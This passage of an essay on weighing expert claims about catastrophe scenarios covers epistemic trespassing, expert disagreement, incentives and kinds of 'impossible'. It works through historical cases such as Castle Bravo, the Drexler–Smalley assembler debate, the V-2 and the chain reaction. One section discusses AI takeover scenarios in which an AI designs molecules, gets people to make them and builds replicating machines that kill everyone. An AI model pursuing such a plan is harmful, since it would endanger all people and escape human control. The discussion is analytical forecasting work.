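Experts can avoid trespassing by making conditional claims. In Ballantyne's view, an expert who says "if another field shows this, then that follows" stays within their own field. The question to the port manager in the previous section has this form. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that an expert witness in court doesn't avoid trespassing merely by adding a disclaimer that a remark is not an expert opinion. Similarly, someone who says "I'm no AI specialist, but this is decades away" is still making a forecast about AI.

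Noah Smith, whose own forecast about bioterror lies outside his field, objected to Ballantyne's essay in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, where he asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The question is fair because a profession can claim authority beyond its members' experience. Virologists have trained many beginners, but few have watched beginners work with a capable AI system, so people defer to them on that subject partly out of courtesy. Ballantyne himself suspects that people must go outside their fields to answer most important questions. He advises them to test their conclusions on a colleague from the other field.

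### Who can bridge two fields

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise, which helps in choosing such a colleague. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do a field's work, and *interactional expertise* is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, though he never did the research himself. In one test, physicists in the field compared his answers to technical questions with those of a real gravitational-wave physicist, and most could not tell which were his.

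Interactional expertise comes from long conversation with practitioners, and reading papers is not enough. Someone who designs tests of AI models with bench scientists could have it in biology, and an engineer who installs robots in other companies' factories could have it in several industries. Kaelber can do some of the work on both sides of the pandemic dispute. One way to check someone thought to understand both sides is to ask working virologists whether that person raises the problems a colleague would.

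People who work across fields are most useful for finding where specialists misunderstand each other. They can explain to an AI forecaster why a written protocol leaves things out, and to a virologist what a model can now do that it couldn't a year ago. They are less reliable on how hard the hands-on work is, because they know that mainly from what practitioners tell them. They may also pick up a field's blind spots as they learn its vocabulary.

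### When the experts disagree

Two qualified experts may still contradict each other. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to choose between them: the arguments each one offers, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of the two (including their credentials), each one's interests and biases, and each one's track record.

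A reader who can't judge the technical points can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a practised debater can fake it. In the pandemic dispute, a reader could check whether the doubter can answer objections about attackers who already have some training, and whether the person raising the alarm can answer objections about the laboratory work.

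Counting heads is risky because opinions may not be independent. Suppose a virologist is three times as likely to call a step impossible if it really is impossible as if it is feasible, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If a second virologist with the same record reaches the same answer independently, the combined ratio is 9. Goldman shows that in general the second opinion multiplies the ratio by

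P(second agrees | first says so, claim true) ÷ P(second agrees | first says so, claim false).

If the second virologist would follow the first 80% of the time whether the first was right or wrong, the ratio of those two probabilities is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and the second opinion adds nothing. Ten virologists who all rely on the same argument about deadliness and contagion are therefore much weaker evidence than ten who investigated separately. The same is true of ten AI safety researchers who learned their argument from the same essay. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that a follower's opinion can add evidence, for instance if the follower chose carefully whom to follow.

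Reputation is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked 123 people in medicine, ecology and other life sciences to predict how well they and their colleagues would answer factual questions from their fields. People's ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, even where most participants had only heard one another's one-minute introductions. But the ratings were only weakly related to accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant in any of the six workshops. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people and at most ten questions, so the study could have missed a moderate link. More usefully, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as its most respected member, or more accurate, in all but one workshop. This is a reason to consult several insiders before giving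 much weight to a famous one.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check. Nobody has a track record of predicting catastrophes that end civilization, but many experts have made smaller predictions that a reader can check, such as what AI would be unable to do in protein design by a certain year.

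### Incentives and selection

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. Still, a favourable report is weaker evidence when a drug company sponsored the study than when a nonprofit did.

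Insiders can have reasons to play a danger down. A virologist who works with dangerous pathogens might face new restrictions if governments took AI-made pandemics seriously, and a plant manager may dislike the idea that a machine could run the plant. People who specialize in a danger have the opposite incentive, since biosecurity groups and AI safety organizations would probably lose funding if their subject turned out to be minor. Goldman notes that a whole research community may habitually overstate its evidence to outsiders to win money, and that outsiders will find this hard to detect because the colleagues they might ask have the same bias. A person's job doesn't always show which incentive they have. An officer can use an AI threat to argue for a larger budget, and an AI company's warnings may advertise its product or invite regulation.

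Selection can distort a panel even if every member is honest. Suppose 20% of virologists are very worried about AI, and the worried ones are three times as likely to accept an invitation to a workshop on AI risk. About 43% of those who attend will be very worried, more than twice the share in the profession. The bias can also run the other way. A journalist who wants a sceptic will find one, and scientists who become alarmed may leave the laboratory for policy work, so those who remain are less worried on average than the original group.

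An expert's motives don't refute their argument, so readers who can follow the argument can ignore the motives. A calculation of how much steel a robot factory needs is equally good whoever paid for it. But readers take much of what experts say on trust, and then motives matter because they affect how likely the expert would be to say it if it were false.

Statements against a person's own interest deserve extra weight, as when a virologist asks for tighter rules on virology. Suppose a disinterested specialist calls a danger serious 90% of the time when it is serious and 20% of the time when it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. For a specialist whose funding depends on the danger, the figures might be 98% and 60%, a ratio of only about 1.6. But if that specialist calls the danger minor, the ratio in favour of its being minor is 20 (40% to 2%), compared with 8 (80% to 10%) for the disinterested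 specialist.

### A checklist for a named expert

No expert will do well on every question below when the subject is an AI catastrophe. The answers help show which parts of an expert's statement rest on experience and which parts someone else should judge.

1. Which step does the expert's claim concern, and is it a claim about that step or about the whole scenario?
2. Has this person done the work in question, and how soon did they learn whether they had got it right?
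3. What in the scenario goes beyond that experience, such as a deliberate attacker, a major war or a machine more capable than any human?
4. Does the conclusion depend on a forecast from another field, and who in that field has checked it?
5. Which of the expert's earlier predictions can anyone now verify?
6. Did the people who agree reach their view independently?
7. What would the expert gain or lose if others believed the claim, and who chose this person to speak?

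## Sorting objections: physical law, engineering, skill, cost and time

An expert who does well on that checklist can still mean different things by "that can't be done". A metallurgist who says it about a new alloy may mean that the alloy would break a law of physics, or only that no company would pay for it. The difference matters in AI scenarios because better planning removes some obstacles but not others.

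### Six meanings of "impossible"

| What the expert means | Could a more capable planner remove the obstacle? | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks a physical law | No, though a planner may find a route to the same outcome that the law allows | A calculation with a wide margin that other people have checked |
| No known design works | Often, if the fault lies in the designs tried so far | A working prototype, or something in nature that already does it |
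| It needs skill that few people have | Partly, by coaching beginners, hiring the skilled or automating the work | Trials in which people attempt the task with and without AI |
| It costs too much | Often, by finding a cheaper method or a richer backer | Price trends, and the cost of the nearest thing already built |
| It takes too long | Only the time that goes into planning, mistakes and waiting for decisions | A schedule that separates those delays from growing, curing or shipping |
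| Nobody would want to | No, but people's motives differ, and an AI's may differ more | Records of past attempts and of what groups say they want |

Experts don't always say which kind of objection they are making, and some haven't considered it. A useful follow-up question is "What would have to change for you to withdraw that objection?" If an engineer calls a scenario impossible but then answers "the price of the motors", the objection is about cost.

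Skill is the obstacle that AI is removing most visibly. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an AI system that manipulates individual molecules, a job that normally takes a trained microscopist. Time limits are harder to remove. If a cell culture needs five days to grow, a brilliant planner can avoid growing it twice, or can look for faster-growing cells, but can't make that culture finish in two days.

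### Two questions for any objection

The first question is whether the objection rules out every means or only the familiar one. During the Second World War, the British scientific adviser Lord Cherwell doubted that Germany had a long-range rocket because he was thinking of solid fuel, but the V-2 used liquid fuel. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that one working design is enough to show that something is feasible, while a proof of impossibility has to cover every design, including those nobody has imagined. Physical laws are valuable because they can do this. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual-motion machine, so nobody needs to inspect each new one.

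This asymmetry also protects bad ideas, because hardly anyone can rule out every possible design for something. An objection that covers only the familiar methods can rule out only those methods, and it leaves open whether any other method would work.

The second question is whether the objection rests on a calculation that other people can check. An expert who does a calculation has to write down the assumptions, so readers can ask what was left out and how wrong the numbers would have to be to change the answer. Two calculations by American nuclear weapons scientists, eight years apart, show how much these details matter.

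### Atmospheric ignition and Castle Bravo

Some physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the heat would make nearby nuclei fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Calculations before the first test in July 1945 convinced them that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report.

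The burning can spread only if the reactions release energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. The three physicists compared the two rates over a wide range of temperatures and found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. When they did not know a number, they chose one that made ignition more likely, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei could react whenever they touched. They also looked for reactions they might have missed, such as those involving hydrogen from steam that a bomb might raise over an ocean.

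Their margin shrank as the assumed temperature rose, which they called disquieting. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such temperatures, and in a larger fireball the hot electrons would lose still more energy to light. They still asked for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, its designers had expected about 6, with a range of 4 to 8. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* records that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

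The designers had overlooked a reaction. The bomb's solid fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they had counted on only lithium-6 to add to the yield. Lithium-6 made up 40% of the lithium, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The rest was lithium-7, and The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* explains that it turned partly into tritium, which fuses very energetically.

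Secrecy kept outsiders from seeing these figures. But someone with no training in weapons physics who had seen both calculations could have noticed that Bravo was the first American test of this kind of fuel, so there was no earlier result to compare with the prediction. They could also have asked how anyone knew that more than half of the lithium would do nothing. The stated range of 4 to 8 megatons evidently allowed for errors in the reactions the designers had included, but hardly at all for the possibility that they had left a reaction out.

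Bravo's designers needed a best estimate of the yield, which could be too high or too low, while Konopinski and his colleagues only needed to know whether energy losses would stay above energy gains. They had also chosen assumptions that favored ignition, so their conclusion that it wouldn't happen didn't depend on anyone predicting a bomb's yield correctly. Bravo was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and two and a half times as powerful as expected, and it did not ignite the atmosphere.

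### Smalley, Drexler and the molecular assembler

The longest dispute over whether a machine from a catastrophe scenario is possible at all concerns *molecular assemblers*. K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed them in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. An assembler would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exact positions, and could build an enormous range of products, including more assemblers. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a form of carbon, said the book got him started in nanotechnology, but he later became the book's best-known critic.

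Smalley gave an early version of his argument in a 1997 interview with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He said that up to 20 atoms take part in a typical reaction and each can move in three directions, so a builder has to control 60 movements at once. But he granted that a robot hand with a catalyst or enzyme at its fingertip could probably do it. By September 2001, in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he had dropped that concession, and his answer to how soon such robots would arrive was "never".

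Smalley gave two reasons, both of which he called fundamental problems, and Finney (2001) copied them at length to a mailing list. The "fat fingers" problem is that an assembler placing one atom must also control all the atoms around it, and would need a separate manipulator, or finger, for each. The fingers are themselves made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit in the space where the reaction takes place, which is about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. The "sticky fingers" problem is that the finger's atoms would bond to the atom it was carrying, so it often couldn't let go in the right place.

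That wording made Smalley's objections sound like physical laws, but he named no law and published no calculation in the article. The objections also ruled out only machines with a finger for every atom. Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such a machine. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in every living cell, position molecules precisely without such fingers. Drexler also quoted a remark Smalley had made less than a year before the article, that scientists who call something impossible are "probably wrong".

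Chemical & Engineering News published the letter and three others in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Smalley raised a new objection in his answer. If the assembler used something like an enzyme, he wrote, it would have to work in water, so it could never make steel, a silicon crystal or most other materials of modern technology. If it worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew.

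Drexler chose the second option and described a miniature factory in which conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together without liquid or enzymes. Each molecule's atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours, so the factory would not need fingers to hold individual atoms, and exact positioning would prevent most unwanted encounters. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose a different target. He expected such factories to perform millions of steps a second, as reliably as the switching operations in a computer.

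In the last letter Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. This is his best objection, and it is an engineering objection that experiments can test. He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children".

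Both men had something at stake. Smalley was a leading advocate of public funding for nanotechnology, and Baum notes that he believed talk of its dangers threatened public support. Drexler chaired an institute he had co-founded to prepare society for such technologies.

Drexler's allies argued better about whether molecular assembly could work than about when it would arrive. Freitas and Merkle pointed out that many reactions involve only two reactants, one fixed to a surface and one on the tip of a tool, and that experimenters had already carried out a reaction in this way. They also suggested that the first assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019, because 45 years had separated the first hand-operated self-copying machine from the first automatic one and they assumed that microscopic machines would need the same interval. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular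 assembly*, expected molecular assembly to be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s.

### What the National Research Council concluded

The US Congress had meanwhile asked for an independent assessment. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), drew on a workshop of experts and sided with neither man. It found that the technical arguments for molecular manufacturing used accepted scientific knowledge but described things that could only be built with tools that did not exist. Modelling could therefore show that a structure would be stable, but not how to make it.

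The committee said nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions that would work, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

The committee responded to the claim of impossibility by listing quantities to measure, which was a good way to handle an objection that can't be settled by argument alone. But the committee gave forecasters no probability, and readers can easily mistake "cannot be reliably predicted" for "unlikely".

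### Molecular machines in AI takeover scenarios

In 1986, Drexler named replicating assemblers and "thinking machines" as basic threats to life. Later writers combined them in one scenario. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky described an AI that designs biological molecules, gets people to make them, and uses them as a step toward building molecular machines. In a 2022 essay, he described the machines as "diamondoid bacteria" that replicate using sunlight and air, then kill everyone at once.

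An assembler is convenient in such a story because an AI that had one would need none of the factories, suppliers or maintenance crews that plant engineers and logistics planners expect to delay it. Yudkowsky offers the assembler as an example of the least a superintelligence could do, so a chemist who refutes the example has not refuted the whole threat model. But without the assembler, the AI needs factories and crews again, which makes the scenario slower and easier to notice.

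Critics who knew the laboratory work mostly didn't say "never", as Smalley had. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms and molecules with microscope tips, debated the subject in 2004 and 2005 with Chris Phoenix, a supporter of Drexler. Moriarty accepted that a tip can make chemical bonds in chosen places, but pressed for a specific sequence of reactions that would lead from there to a machine. In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal responded directly to the AI version of the argument, saying that after decades of mostly theoretical work nobody had built even a small diamond structure in this way. These objections concern design and time, and new results can weaken both.

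### Atom-by-atom construction in 2025 and 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose papers include Freitas and Merkle as co-authors, has now reported some results. Its researchers described their method in late 2025. It reverses the usual microscope arrangement, so that a flat silicon chip is the building site and molecules standing on the opposite surface are the tools. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which each tool carried a pair of carbon atoms. The team brought chip and tool together until a bond formed, then pulled them apart, leaving the pair on the chip. This worked in 327 of 351 attempts, with success rates of 84% to 97% depending on the step. The team arranged nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in an X, and in other experiments built a second pair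 onto the first.

For this reaction, at least, neither of Smalley's finger problems remains, because one tool does the work without extra fingers and then lets go. The team could hardly have predicted the release from theory, since their calculations gave the two competing bonds almost equal strength, with the one that had to break slightly stronger. A planner using today's calculation methods would also have had to run the experiment.

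*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) shows why Smalley's short list was the better argument. On bare silicon, the same kind of tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom. The researchers then replaced a germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, so Drexler's remedy of changing the conditions worked in this case. But the company has shown only a short list of reactions. It also hopes to sell the technology and has not made the underlying data public.

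This is still very far from a self-copying machine. If each step works 93% of the time, nine steps in a row succeed about half the time (0.93⁹ ≈ 52%), and a hundred succeed less than once in a thousand tries. To have an even chance of finishing a thousand steps, the builder needs an error rate below about 0.07% per step, or a way to correct mistakes. Blue and colleagues made a first correction by removing a stray silicon atom. All this work took place in a vacuum at −269 °C, or at −196 °C for some of the silicon removal, and each new carbon pair needed a fresh tool.

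Smalley also pointed out in 1997 that a machine that adds one atom at a time takes years to make anything large, unless billions of them work side by side. Nobody has answered that objection with an experiment. Ventura, who is sympathetic to Drexler, still calls the molecular factory "a long-term goal" in *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026).

### Which objections last

An objection from physical law deserves lasting weight if someone has done the calculation, others have checked it, and the margin is wide enough to survive a missed reaction like the one in the Castle Bravo test. Such an objection applies even to a superintelligence. An objection based on an inherently slow process, such as growth or transport, is nearly as durable, but it applies only to pathways that need that process.

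Objections about design, skill and cost can be correct and important when an expert makes them, but they eventually stop being true, so each should come with a date and a sign to watch for. For assemblers, the signs might be error rates below one in a thousand or a tool that builds another tool. Until such signs appear, the objection should lower the estimate for the next few years a great deal and the estimate for 2060 much less.

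The objection that "nobody would want to" weakens as more people become able to carry out an attack. Suppose one person in a million would do it if able to. If a thousand people have the ability, there is about one chance in a thousand that at least one of them is willing. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63%, even though nobody's motives have changed. The objection therefore depends on the obstacles of skill and cost that keep the group small.

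An objection can also rest on a poor argument and still be a good short-term forecast. Someone who took Smalley's 2001 "never" to mean "not in the next 25 years" would have been right about assemblers, and closer than Freitas, Merkle or Kurzweil. His long experience of chemistry probably told him that the work would be very hard, and he used the fingers argument to try to explain why. When an insider's reasons fail, some of their doubt may still be worth keeping as a forecast for the coming years.

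## Past cases in which insiders wrongly dismissed a forecast

Smalley's argument about fingers was wrong, but his doubt about assemblers has held up for 25 years. In other disputes, the insiders' doubts proved wrong as well as their arguments, sometimes within two years. The cases below can't show how often that happens, because people retell the dramatic mistakes and forget the rest, but they show how very capable people came to make such mistakes.

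### The German rocket

In November 1939 an anonymous informant sent the British naval attaché in Oslo a report on German weapons that mentioned rockets and an experimental station at Peenemünde, near the Baltic coast. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history of the war, Britain learned almost nothing more about the rockets for three years. Then agents began to report rocket trials, and in April 1943 the government put a junior minister, Duncan Sandys, in charge of finding out whether Germany was about to bombard London.

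British rocket experts made the threat hard to believe. The rockets they knew burned cordite, a solid propellant, so they calculated how big a cordite rocket would need to be to match the agents' reports. One paper described a missile 95 feet long that needed a launcher about 100 yards long. In May, Sandys gave a tentative weight of 70 tons, with a warhead of up to ten tons. In June, aircraft photographed objects at Peenemünde that seemed to be 38 feet long and seven feet across. The experts still didn't know what fuel the rocket used, and they inferred a weight of 60 to 100 tons.

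On 29 June Churchill's scientific adviser, the physicist Lord Cherwell, made the case for doubt to the Defence Committee, saying he found it hard to believe that the Germans would spend so much effort on such an unwieldy weapon. Because the rockets lay in plain view at Peenemünde, he suspected they were a hoax to hide something real, possibly a flying bomb. His doubts about the weapon the experts had described to him were sound. But the actual rocket, later known as the V-2, burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, weighed nearly 13 tons, carried a warhead of just under one ton, and needed only a simple platform for launching.

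R. V. Jones, a physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, told the same meeting that he believed in the rocket, but would not say when it would be ready. He had spent less time on what a rocket would have to be like and more on what the Germans were doing. He later explained his reasoning in a lecture, the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence* (1947). Some of his best evidence came from a German clerk's circular about petrol coupons, which listed experimental stations apparently in order of importance. Peenemünde ranked above several that Britain knew to be important, and the Germans would hardly have invited an air raid there to support a hoax. British bombers attacked Peenemünde on 17 August.

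At about the same time, a British fuel expert named Lubbock returned from the United States, where he had seen liquid rocket fuels and learned that a pump could feed them into the engine. Within days he had sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket of about the right size. Ten of the eleven members of an expert committee then agreed that such a rocket could carry at least a ton for 200 miles. But the experts did not revise everything else they had inferred from cordite. Many still expected a huge rocket fired from some kind of mortar, and reconnaissance crews wasted effort looking for the mortars. In October Cherwell still thought the rocket would prove to be "a mare's nest", because he was picturing one that weighed about 60 tons.

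By the time the first V-2s hit England in September 1944, Jones's section had estimated that the rocket weighed 12 tons and carried a one-ton warhead. Britain's rocket experts had said 80 tons, with a ten-ton warhead. This account comes from Jones himself, but the official figures for the V-2 support his section's estimate.

Cherwell was right about the flying bomb, which the Germans were testing at Peenemünde and which reached London three months before the rocket did. In 1940 he had also quickly accepted Jones's evidence that German bombers were steering by radio beams, though a leading authority on radio waves had called this impossible. The people who took the rocket seriously made large mistakes of their own. In May 1943 many expected an attack within weeks, but it came 16 months later. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that one ten-ton warhead an hour for a month could in theory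 kill 108,000 people, but the V-2 killed about 2,700 in Britain in seven months.

The British experts wrongly assumed that a big rocket must burn solid fuel. Hardly anyone in Britain had worked on liquid-fuelled rockets, although the American Robert Goddard had launched one in 1926. The German army had faced the same question earlier and handled it better. In January 1932 the head of its ballistics section, Colonel Becker, reported that black powder was the only practical propellant "at the moment", but he let a subordinate keep working on liquid fuels. Less than three years later, two liquid-fuelled rockets climbed nearly a mile and a half.

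Jones thought British experts were mostly better than their German counterparts, yet they were repeatedly wrong about new German weapons. He concluded that an expert is one source among others, a spy who reports on the laws of nature. If the expert's report conflicts with the other evidence, both need rechecking, and the expert should not have the final word. The same could apply to a virologist's view of an AI scenario, which is probably the best available report on viruses but still has to fit with reports from people who test what AI systems can do.

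### Rutherford and "moonshine"

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that anyone who spoke of using atomic energy was "talking moonshine". People often leave out the rest of the sentence. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as having qualified the claim with "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". In another, less cautious version of the speech, he adds that people were unlikely ever to get commercial value from the atom.

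Rutherford had numbers to support his view. Two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million caused one. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the beam used nearly six million times as much energy as the splits released (10⁸ ÷ 17 ≈ 5.9 million). Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". Rutherford was right about this method, and nobody has ever built a power station that uses it.

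But the calculation covered only one method. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had identified the neutron the year before. In 1934 the Soviet theorist Lev Landau said that getting energy from charged particles looked like science fiction, but that everything would change if someone found a reaction in which one neutron released others. In January 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if anyone could produce them with little energy. The same month, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical use of nuclear energy seemed.

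### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin for London, read about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper and was annoyed by it. While walking that autumn, he realized that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. One split would lead to two, then four, then eight, and after 23 doublings to about 8.4 million, so the reaction could overcome even the inefficiency Rutherford had calculated.

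Szilard did not know which element would do this. He applied for patents in 1934 and assigned the one on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He also took Rutherford an idea that still used charged particles, in two stages. Rutherford knew those stages were hopelessly inefficient, and he more or less threw Szilard out.

There is a good case that physicists were right to ignore Szilard before 1939. His patent relied partly on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist, and one of its reactions would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it. The patent did not describe a bomb or a reactor that would have worked. Some parts of it were right, but a reader needs to know about fission to identify them.

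Szilard's defenders answer that his colleagues hadn't read the patent, so its flaws can't explain why they turned him down. Most of his colleagues did not believe that anyone would ever release atomic energy on a large scale. His favourite candidate for a chain reaction, beryllium, looked promising because other physicists had published a wrong mass for helium. He also named uranium, though for a poor reason.

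The physicists' doubt about Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction was reasonable, but their lack of interest in testing it is harder to defend. Szilard wanted about £2,000 to test the elements one by one, and couldn't raise it. Given the stakes, a backer who gave him only a small chance of success could still have thought the money well spent. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was already splitting uranium by bombarding it with neutrons, but didn't realize it.

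In December 1938 even Szilard gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. That month two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. The uranium nuclei were breaking in two. In late January 1939 Szilard cabled the Admiralty to ask it to disregard his letter.

### Fermi's ten percent

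People who warn about AI often tell the story of how Enrico Fermi responded to Leo Szilard's concern about nuclear chain reactions. Around 1 February 1939, when both men were in New York and physicists had just discovered fission, Szilard proposed that physicists keep their results secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard had first thought of a chain reaction in 1933, more than five years earlier. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, goes straight from the 1933 idea to Fermi's reaction, which makes it look as if Fermi rejected the original idea.

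Fermi's 10% estimate was defensible, because nobody had yet measured whether splitting uranium released any spare neutrons, but he was wrong to treat it as a reason to carry on as usual. Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought they should assume it would happen and take precautions.

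Fermi also changed his mind quickly. In March, experiments showed that fission does release neutrons, about two or three per fission, and he agreed to delay publication. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes the group's attempt to restrict what others could learn about chain reactions. The attempt soon failed because a team in Paris published its own results. In December 1942, Fermi ran the first reactor.

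The supplement treats one suggested physical argument for Fermi's doubt, that a chain reaction would already have blown up the Earth if it were possible, as an excuse that his defenders made up. Fermi may not have made this argument, but physicists of his time did reason this way. Badash and colleagues quote a letter in which Rutherford told a friend not to worry about atomic disintegration, because it would have "happened long ago on this ancient planet" if it were feasible. Otto Frisch, who had just worked out with Lise Meitner how uranium splits, concluded from the existence of uranium deposits that a chain reaction would not work.

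The supplement's reply to the argument is correct. People can arrange atoms in ways that nature doesn't, so the survival of uranium ore is little evidence of how purified uranium would behave in a reactor. Some people similarly argue that if a virus could be both very deadly and very contagious, evolution would already have produced one. This argument has some force because evolution has produced a great many viruses, but an attacker might select for deadliness, which evolution does not.

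### The bomb

When Robert Oppenheimer first heard about fission from a colleague in Berkeley, he promptly offered a proof that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope. Within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons, and soon he was talking about bombs.

Others accepted fission but doubted anyone could make a bomb from it. Bohr pointed out in April 1939 that a bomb would need a rare form of uranium, which is extremely hard to separate from the common form. He said making one would take "the entire efforts of a country". In Britain, the government's chief scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, also thought nobody could make a bomb. So did Frederick Lindemann, who later became Lord Cherwell and doubted the German rocket.

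In spring 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of the rare form of uranium, not the tons estimated earlier. Their result revived the British project and then the American one, and by 1941 Cherwell was advising Churchill to go ahead. Bohr's estimate of the work was roughly right, since the Americans built industrial towns and employed more than 100,000 people. But he was wrong to assume that the cost would stop every country, because the war made the United States willing to pay it.

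### Horsepox

Researchers had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA by 2002, but poxviruses are much larger and more complicated, and people in policy discussions often found that reassuring. The virologist David Evans and his colleague Ryan Noyce, at the University of Alberta, later made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA and published the result in January 2018. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that may no longer exist in nature.

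It is hard to name a leading virologist who had called synthesizing horsepox impossible. Some people did doubt it, since Evans said he had partly wanted to end an argument about whether it was feasible. But by 2015 advisers to the World Health Organization had already accepted that DNA synthesis made it impossible ever to rule out the return of smallpox. Horsepox is therefore a weaker example of expert error than the rocket or the chain reaction. The mistaken belief was the vaguer one that a poxvirus's size would keep its synthesis out of reach for a long time.

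Once the result was known, the argument mostly shifted from feasibility to whether Evans should have done the work and who should screen orders for synthetic DNA. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons policy, thought the experiment had brought a return of smallpox closer. Evans answered that the risk had been there all along.

The experiment provides much less evidence about what a beginner could do. Evans had studied poxviruses for decades and had a well-equipped laboratory. A World Health Organization committee noted that the work had not required exceptional knowledge or skill, but what seems unexceptional to smallpox specialists may be far beyond an amateur. The result disproved the objection that no known method works, but trials with actual beginners were still needed to settle the objection about skill.

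### Reusable rockets

Until recently a rocket's first stage, or booster, normally flew once and fell into the sea. SpaceX planned to land its boosters and fly them again. At an industry meeting in Singapore in June 2013, Richard Bowles of Arianespace, the European company that then dominated commercial launches, called this a dream. He said the same of launches for $5 million or $15 million, and added that people have to wake up from their dreams on their own.

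Past experience gave Bowles some support. The Space Shuttle was partly reusable, and NASA had spent months and a great deal of money getting each shuttle ready to fly again. A booster that lands must also save some fuel for landing, so it can't lift as much.

SpaceX landed a booster in December 2015 and flew a used one in March 2017. By the end of 2025, one of its boosters had flown more than 30 times.

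After the first landings, competitors objected instead that reuse would not save money. Tory Bruno, head of the American company United Launch Alliance, estimated that boosters would have to fly about ten times on average to break even. Musk put the figure at two or three. He said that reuse reduced the payload by less than 40%, and that recovering and refurbishing a booster cost less than 10% of the price of a new one. Because both men made the same kind of calculation, an outsider could at least see which numbers to ask about.

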